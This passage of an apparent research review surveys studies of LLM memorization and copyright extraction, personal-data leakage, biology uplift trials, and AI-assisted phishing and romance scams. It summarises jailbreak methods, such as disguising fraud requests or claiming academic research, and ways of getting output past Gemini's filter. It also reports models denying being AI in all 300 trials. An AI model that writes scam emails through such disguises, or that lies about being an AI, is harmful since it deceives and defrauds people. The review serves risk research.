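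These percentages measure something different from those in the January study. Liu and colleagues counted a word as reproduced if it fell within a run of as few as five matching words in any of the outputs. For a book of 300 passages, that means searching 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this procedure is invalid. Cooper has a stake as a co-author of the January study, but the objections are strong. Five words in a row can easily match by chance. The summaries also came from the books and kept the order of events, so a model could rebuild short phrases from names and details in the prompt. Liu and colleagues removed matches that copied five or more words directly from the prompt, but this doesn't catch phrases that a model rebuilt.

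Cooper also complained that the study did not report how long the matches were. A version of the paper that does report their lengths mostly supports him. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. Applying that 5.6% to the average of 49% puts roughly 3% of a book in long runs. Long runs covered much more of a few books, including 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o, and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

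To check for coincidence, Liu and colleagues compared outputs written for one book with an unrelated book and found an average match of 11%. That is well below their main results, but the comparison doesn't test whether the summaries gave away the wording, because those summaries described a different book. They did not run a test on books published after the models' training, which would have checked this. They also found that summaries closer to the book's wording did not lead to longer matches. This is good evidence that the long runs are real, but weak evidence about the short ones.

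Another of their experiments shows how the measure can mislead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on simple machine-written stories and tested it on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The share of the book that counted as reproduced rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest copied run stayed at 18 words, so the model had probably become better at expanding summaries.

Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorized text. The study's most useful result may be its test of Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released that model both before and after safety training. Before safety training, the model reproduced up to 92% of a book on Liu and colleagues' measure, with runs of up to 2,680 words, which no summary could account for. Safety training cut the share to between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 50% and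 80%. The percentages share the measure's faults, but the same pattern appeared in ChatGPT, where safety training also suppressed the text without deleting it.

Output filters can also hide memorized text. In both book studies, Google's filter sometimes detected that Gemini was reciting a published work and returned an empty answer. Such a filter can only block text that the model has already produced, so each successful block confirms that the model had memorized the text. Ahmed and colleagues also found ways to keep getting output from Gemini despite the filter.

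These findings matter in court, where authors and publishers are suing AI companies for copying their work. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. The companies also argue that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because it turns the books into something new. In 2025 two American courts accepted that training can be fair use, but both noted that the authors had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their books. Liu and colleagues, who include a law professor, argue that recovered text could replace the originals and that weak safeguards should count against the companies. A German court has held that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI was appealing that ruling in January 2026. But extraction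 is not a practical substitute for buying a book, since recovering an imperfect Harry Potter took a jailbreak and $120. Cooper estimates that Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o alone cost over $11,000 and produced scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. Cooper agrees that a model can be a copy of what it has memorized, but doubts that this will settle the question of infringement.

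### Personal information since ChatGPT

Researchers can check whether a model has reproduced a book by comparing its output with the original. They usually have no original to check private details against, so most studies of personal information use small models whose training data the researchers know. The 2025 study of email addresses, for example, used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

A 2026 study of task bots, which handle jobs such as bookings, argues that they do not memorize what customers type because developers train them to respond to those messages, not to reproduce them. Any leak therefore has to come from the text that the bot learns to write. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) examines whether attacks that recover personal information in one language also work in others. There is some reason for concern, since earlier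 research on multilingual models found that, among similar languages, those with less training text tended to show more memorization.

Such studies can explain how leaks happen, but they can't show how much a commercial chatbot leaks today. A commercial model is far larger, so it tends to memorize more, but its developer may have removed personal details from the data, trained the model to withhold them and added a filter. The most detailed public count of leaks from a deployed chatbot still seems to be the one from ChatGPT in 2023.

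### Remedies

If repetition causes memorization, removing duplicates from the training data should reduce it. Nasr and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models trained both with and without duplicates, and found that removing duplicates did not reduce memorization as much as expected.

| Pythia model | Share of output that was memorized | Estimated memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
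| 1.4 billion parameters, duplicates kept | 0.453% | 4.37 million |
| 1.4 billion parameters, duplicates removed | 0.578% | 4.15 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, duplicates kept | 0.548% | 6.76 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, duplicates removed | 0.596% | 6.76 million |

The total fell by 5% in the smaller model and hardly at all in the larger one, while both models output memorized text slightly more often. Nasr and colleagues attribute the small drop to the coarse method, which removes copies of whole documents but leaves in place a paragraph quoted on thousands of different pages. They could not explain the increase in memorized output. Finer methods might do better, but they would not help with a telephone number that the model memorized from a single page.

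Differential privacy addresses that case directly. It is a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Suppose two sets of training data, D and D′, differ by one example. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The developer chooses the small numbers ε and δ. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, adding one page to the data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A model that would almost never print a certain telephone number without training on that page will still almost never print it after training on the page. Developers do this by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate and the training more expensive.

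The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears more than once. If the number is on ten pages, the limit rises from e to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which offers little protection. A developer could treat all the pages about one person as a single example, but on the open web nobody knows which pages those are. Popular novels can't be protected this way either, because copies and quotations of them are everywhere. Neither the ChatGPT attack nor the book studies tested models trained with this guarantee.

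The most reliable way to prevent a model from leaking a text is to leave that text out of pretraining. This is feasible for a known list of books, though the model then learns nothing from them. It is harder for personal details, which are scattered over millions of pages and often look no different from a shop's opening hours and telephone number.

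## Trials of whether AI help makes people more capable in biology

A few groups of researchers have run trials in which some people do a biology task with a model and others do it without one, because chatbot transcripts can't show whether a model makes people more capable.

Novices using models from 2025 answered hard biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet, but the same generation of models made little measurable difference in the laboratory. Researchers disagree about why the results differ and whether newer models would do better.

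### How an uplift trial works

The researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and a model. Both groups do the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who was in which group. If participants chose their own group, the more confident or experienced ones might all choose the model, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of ability from the effect of the model. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly, so any remaining gap between the groups' scores comes from the model or from chance.

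When participants either succeed or fail, the usual measure of uplift is a ratio:

uplift = share of the model group that succeeds / share of the internet group that succeeds

A ratio of 1 means the success rates with and without the model are the same. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 out of 100 succeed without it. The ratio is 2, but some of that difference could be luck. Researchers therefore also report a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in 95% of repeated trials. In this example the interval runs from about 0.99 to 4.1, so the model may have quadrupled the success rate or had no effect. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.6 to 2.5.

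The comparison group has the internet because a real attacker would have it too. The designers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, because if they do, a low score may only mean that the model refused to help.

### Planning on paper

Two studies from 2024, both using now-obsolete models, differed on this last point. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, work in teams on plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two models. Teams with the first model scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The teams used the models with their public safeguards and complained of refusals, so the study can't show what information the models could have provided without safeguards.

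OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training, gave participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused less, and graded their answers on a ten-point scale. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI did not consider these gains statistically significant. Both gains were larger for the experts, although novices were the main worry at the time.

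Such trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run one as of July 2025. It evidently did not count OpenAI's older study, and Meta had mentioned a trial with novices but published no figures. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without an unrestricted Claude, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The people with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

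All three studies graded documents. A plan that reads well to a grader may still be beyond the person who wrote it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, models scored higher than biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

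The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the companies' classifier filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. All 153 had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were assigned to a group.

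The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. It told participants what to achieve, but they had to find a procedure themselves, pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each had come from.

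Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a flattering one afterwards. The outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models and five people without them completed all three.

The table gives results for everyone who entered the trial, treating dropouts as failures. Some of the counts are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

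| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
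| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%), and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts.

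That is the trial's best evidence of uplift, but two problems weaken it. Hong and colleagues tested each task separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If there were no real effect on any task, five independent tests would still have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold. Excluding people who attended less also removes some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides, because access to a model may affect who keeps attending.

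### Where the 1.42 comes from

The trial's most quoted figure, a 1.42-fold improvement, is not in the table. It is the predicted uplift on a typical task of this kind that nobody had yet tried. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to combine all five tasks in one statistical model, which produced this prediction. The model treats the tasks as related, so the results on each one affect the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' ability.

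The prediction was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is easier to interpret than a confidence interval: if the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside it. By the same calculation, there is about an 86% probability that the models helped at all. (The upper limit of 2.62 also appears in the last row of the table, but the two come from separate calculations.)

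Combining the tasks can change an estimate a great deal. On the three core tasks together, the people with language models did slightly worse, at 0.79 times the rate of the others, but the statistical model estimates an uplift of 1.32 because the language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. This is reasonable when the difference is one person, but 1.32 and 1.42 depend on the assumption that the tasks have something in common. Hong and colleagues also chose this method after they knew that few people had finished, so the figures deserve less weight than the outcome they had registered.

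They also measured partial progress by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people with models than without reached each step except one. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. Still, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

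Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect but reports signs of a modest one, which seems a fair reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* attempts to answer how large an effect would matter. Its forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An average uplift that large is well outside the trial's interval for the models of mid-2025.

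### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. A survey of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or nine people in the whole trial.

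So few people finished that each one changes the ratio considerably. If three more people with access to models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, using the success rate they had observed in the internet group. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Even if the models had tripled the odds, that chance would have been about 75%.

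The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 covers everything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, so the data don't establish either that AI gave novices no help in the laboratory or that the trial missed a real uplift. Because of its low power, the trial could have missed an effect, but that isn't evidence that there was one.

The trial also provides little evidence about the worst an attacker could do. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made their tasks easier than an attacker's. But they could work only during the sessions, could not study at home, and had no special tools built on top of the models. Many used the models sparingly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better, so light use can't simply explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

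### What went wrong with the DNA

Assembling DNA was the only task on which the model group did worse, and much of it is planning. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them before joining them by hand. A good model ought to help a great deal with these choices, since they require no manual skill.

In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with access to models requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed, which makes it look as if the models gave good advice but the participants lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

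Researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the laboratory notebooks and the conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) explain that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA at once, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. The researchers counted again, based on what each person had used in their last attempt.

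| Stage, for the group with models | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

On this reading, 31 of the 60 people who got started had a plan that could not have worked, however skilful they were. Those with a workable plan succeeded about twice as often as the original count suggested. The conversations showed that the models had often given wrong advice, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed. Lack of manual skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and a model that gave better advice might have produced more uplift.

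How much more is unclear. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the model group, which is nearly 1.8 times the rate in the internet group. But the people who chose correctly had probably also read and worked more carefully than the rest. If none of the other 31 could have done the practical work, perfect advice would have left the total at 12. Rodriguez and colleagues say it is impossible to know which of them would have failed anyway, and say only that the success rate could be as high as 41%.

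Counting by the last attempt may also push the rate up. Someone who began with the right pieces, failed through clumsiness and then switched to wrong ones would count as having chosen badly, while anyone who succeeded must have been using the right pieces at the time. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from roughly 26% to 59%.

These figures also can't show whether the models misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. That would require the same recount for the internet group, in which 14 people succeeded. The 21% and the 41% show where people failed, but not why. To find out why, a trial could give one group a correct plan from the start and compare how well the two groups did the practical work.

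Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, which novices often write. They expect that repeating the trial with newer models could show greater uplift. That is plausible, but nobody has published such a repeat yet, and experts also expected a large effect from the 2025 models.

### Novices answering questions

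*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on work done entirely on a computer, and models made a far greater difference. The novices worked through eight sets of biology questions and problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts with only the internet on four of the sets, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

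This interval lies far above 1, so there is little doubt that the models helped. The size of the effect is less certain. The same ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with models and without. Another 47 people with a technical background and programming experience usually did one longer task each. The researchers also describe a roughly fourfold gain on one set as the most extreme case. That is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 4.16, unless the overall figure comes from a statistical model rather than from dividing one average score by another.

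The comparisons may also make the novices look more capable than they were. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The people who answered the written questions were mostly paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have made less effort when they had to search the web themselves.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. Some participants evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A model's test score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a person will do with its help, even on a task done entirely on a computer. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed.

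The ratios of 4.16 for answers and 1.42 for laboratory work are consistent. Models are best at questions of this kind, and each correct answer counts separately, but in the laboratory one wrong choice can spoil weeks of otherwise correct work. This gap is a reason to distrust any risk estimate based on test scores alone.

### Trained biologists

Anthropic has run its own trials with people who need less teaching. In one trial, it gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, 16 hours of working time to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, and twelve also had Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, with its safeguards removed.

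Graders marked each procedure out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The group with the model averaged 64% of full marks, about 1.7 times the internet group's 37%. The difference was statistically significant even with so few people.

No one in either group produced a complete procedure. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and the best of them made two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. A single critical error makes a procedure fail, so even with a score 1.7 times as high, no one had a working procedure. Anthropic also notes that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out.

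Comparisons between models are less reliable. Biologists using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, made 5.6 critical errors on average, while a group using its successor, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The newer model was probably not worse. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in its 16 hours, while the others had three. Uplift ratios are also hard to compare, because they depend as much on how well the comparison group did as on the model. In the Anthropic trial of Opus 4.5, the uplift over a separate internet group was 1.97-fold, higher than the 1.7 for Mythos Preview, although people made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview.

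Working alone with extra tools, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it. So even people with doctorates added little to its work on this task, much as the novices had added little or nothing to the models' answers.

Anthropic's more recent biology tests have no internet-only group, so they can't measure uplift in the same way. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams of three plan a catastrophic biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but people can misjudge how much a tool helped them. In the Active Site trial, participants with models came to see them as less useful over the eight weeks, while those without models grew more convinced that one would have helped.

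In another test of Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with someone skilled in using the model to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, but two of the non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Anthropic treats this as its strongest evidence that the model might substitute for rare expertise. But if specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the first two places by chance one time in five.

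When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three non-specialist teams, the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, but they can't show how wide the gap would have been without it, because every team had the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

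Expert testers also rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. This is consistent with the OpenAI study, in which the experts gained more than the students, but it is far from proof.

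Anthropic can't rule out that its recent models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it applies the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. For new weapons, which are harder to make, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the world's few leading specialists. It based that judgment partly on exercises that it designed for its own product and that involved a few people. In an outside review, MCNAIR urges the company to run trials with more people and to commission independent risk assessments.

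### How much of a barrier is hands-on skill?

Participants in this debate agree that laboratory work requires some knowledge that is hard to get from a text. This tacit knowledge includes both manual skill and an experienced scientist's ability to judge why an experiment has failed. If the need for it is a high barrier, better answers from chatbots won't enable novices to make weapons. Brent and McKelvey have argued that AI companies rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

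Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make the fullest case for that view. They object to treating all such skills as one obstacle. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions can take years, as can learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has described. They accept that the last two skills are real barriers for novices, but think an attacker could do without them because the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills.

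They point out that many people acquire those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter a yearly competition to engineer living things. But most of these people had teachers, and somebody planning an attack would usually have to learn without one.

The Active Site participants had no teachers either, and their results partly support both sides. Growing cells requires clean technique and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard to learn alone. Yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it within eight weeks, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But more than nine in ten of all participants failed to complete a simplified sequence of three tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. The recount of the DNA task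 suggests that much of this failure was in the planning. Models are improving fastest at planning, so a lack of manual skill may be less of a safeguard than the failure rate implies.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, the part outsiders are least able to check, because an essay that spelled out the route would be dangerous to publish. The trial can't test the claim either, because its tasks modelled fairly demanding work. The reanalysis is not a fully independent second opinion, since SecureBio staff worked on both and Nelly Mak is an author of both. But its counts come from the participants' own notebooks and don't depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge.

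The dispute is about novices, although some of the experts who read the chatbot transcripts were more worried about people who already have laboratory skills. Trials with trained biologists have so far measured only their written work, and no one seems to have published a trial that compares their laboratory work with and without a model.

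## Experiments in deceiving people

Fraud is easier to test than biology, where a trial has to find out whether a model helps somebody do something difficult. Writing a convincing email takes no rare skill, and the outcome depends on the reader. Researchers can send volunteers emails written by a model or by a person and count how many people click on the link in each. These experiments leave little doubt that models can write messages that people fall for. It is much less clear whether those messages work better than a skilled person's, mostly because the researchers did not all compare the same things.

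### What a model adds to a scam

In spear phishing, a model can both research each target and write the email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated tool that did both for roughly four cents. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the web for a person and write a profile of their work, projects and colleagues. A second model then wrote an email to fit the profile. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took an average of 34 minutes per person, including about 23 minutes of research.

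The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets and described the wrong person for 4%. The targets made this easier by giving their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. But *When LLMs Go Online* (2024) also found that models with web search were good at looking up personal details, and that up to 95% of what they returned was correct. A criminal who writes to thousands of people can tolerate a few errors, since a wrong detail usually wastes only one email.

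Models can also translate and keep up a conversation for weeks. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text message, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust, almost entirely by text and from scripts.

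All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to improve the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. The main reason they gave was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

### Why these requests are hard to refuse

Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email but complied once the request no longer mentioned fraud. The models never refused to research a target. The researchers warn that stricter refusals would also block legitimate uses, because only the sender's intention separates a good phishing email from an honest one. While few honest people need instructions for a biological weapon, recruiters, charities and salespeople all want short, friendly emails that mention the recipient's work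 and contain a link.

Romance scams are even harder to recognise, because nothing in the first weeks of conversation is harmful in itself. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' filters on artificial conversations, 250 of each kind. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the online shopping scams, but only 2.0% of the romance scams. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of the romance scams. When the researchers read the flagged conversations, they found that innocent remarks had triggered both filters, so neither had detected any romance scams.

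OpenAI's tool is designed mainly to catch abusive or harmful language, so it unsurprisingly missed the tax scams too. The researchers also ran the filters on one message at a time. A filter that checked the whole conversation might detect how quickly the intimacy grew. It might still never be given a request for money to check, because the insiders said a senior human scammer takes over at that point.

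Developers also train chatbots to admit that they are AI when somebody asks. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then asked each model five questions about whether it was AI, repeating each question 20 times. The models denied being AI all 300 times. This should be easier to fix than the problem with emails, since few honest businesses need a chatbot that lies to a customer who sincerely asks.

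### The first trials with real clicks

Heiding's first trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), tested four ways of producing phishing emails on 112 people. Up to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, and up to 79% clicked on emails that people wrote using psychological persuasion techniques. Each method was tested on an average of 28 people, so each rate is uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way.

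A year later, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced, wrote the emails for two of the groups. For one of those two groups, the researchers could correct the emails before sending them.

| Type of email | People | Clicked | 95% confidence interval |
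|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 26 | 3 (12%) | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 24 | 13 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 (54%) | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 25 | 14 (56%) | 37% to 73% |

All three kinds of tailored email clearly outperformed the spam. But the groups were too small to show whether the automated emails did as well as the experts' or much better or worse.

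The comparison was also uneven, because the model wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one email to suit any student or researcher and sent it to their whole group. That is a realistic comparison for a criminal with little time, but it doesn't show that the model could match an expert who also tailored each email to its target.

The participants were probably also easier to fool than strangers. They had told the researchers their field of work and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message about their research was roughly what they expected.

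*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a peer-reviewed version by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), reports the same click rates. These numbers may be circulating as separate evidence. *SoK*, a review by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) of 56 studies of phishing text written by models, cites an industry report that gives click rates of up to 54% for phishing with AI and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both figures match the trial exactly. If the industry report took them from the trial, they come from about 50 volunteers, although they appear to describe real attacks.

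### Six chatbots and 108 older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test whether chatbots would write scam emails and how people would respond to them.

The researchers first sent each of six models 40 requests for messages aimed at older people. Ten of the requests openly asked for a phishing email, and ten didn't mention a crime. The rest used simple jailbreaks, such as a claim to be doing academic research. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick and a DeepSeek model each complied with 70% or more of the requests of at least one kind.

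These rates are rough because each is based on only ten requests. If a model complies with seven out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged all the answers, including those from a larger Google model. The requests that mentioned no crime are also a debatable test of a safeguard, since an honest person might have sent some of them. Compliance is more damning when the request states its criminal purpose outright. Meta's chatbot complied with such a request when it wrote one of the emails that the researchers later sent.

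The recipients were 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, both in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people clicked on a link, which is 11% of the volunteers (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 18%). Measured against the 268 emails sent, the rate was 4.5%.

Eight of the 12 clicks came from Meta's 91 emails, three from Grok's 83 and one from Claude's 22. Nobody clicked on DeepSeek's 40 or GPT's 33. These counts can't show which models are better at deceiving people, because the emails used different stories and most of the numbers are tiny. But an attacker could still use the models that refused most often, since the researchers got usable emails from both Claude and GPT.

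The study included no emails written by people, so it shows that the models' emails worked but not whether they worked better than a human's. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers about a recent real scam that failed when the bank declined the payment.

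### A test on a whole university

In the largest test of personalised phishing emails, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular training against phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a program that, given only an email address, searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email. This cost about three cents per email. The program used open-weight models that an attacker could run privately.

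| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a model | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| Personalised, by hand | 99 | 24 (24.2%) | 17% to 34% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) | 3.0% to 4.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) | 3.3% to 5.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate, to 10.0% of emails sent (not emails delivered). But the rows of the table cover different groups of staff. The program could write personalised emails only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. A larger share of the second group had probably left or rarely used their email, which would lower its click rate.

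The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who did have information online, which allows a fairer comparison. In those groups, an average of about 6.8% clicked on the model's generic email and 4.9% on the one written by hand. Personalised emails had click rates about 1.5 to 2.1 times as high, which is still a real gain and unlikely to be due to chance.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the personalised emails in the second row, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. These emails worked more than twice as well as the model's. In the 2024 trial the model matched the experts, and the results most likely differ because the human here tailored every email. The choice of models may also matter, since Czybik and colleagues picked ones that were cheap to run and did not look for the most persuasive.

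An attacker who wants many clicks would still choose the model. All the model's personalised emails cost Czybik and colleagues about $150, or 45 cents per click, while the expert spent nearly half an hour per click. For someone trying to deceive one particular person, such as the head of a finance department, the expert's higher success rate would matter far more than the time saved by using the model.

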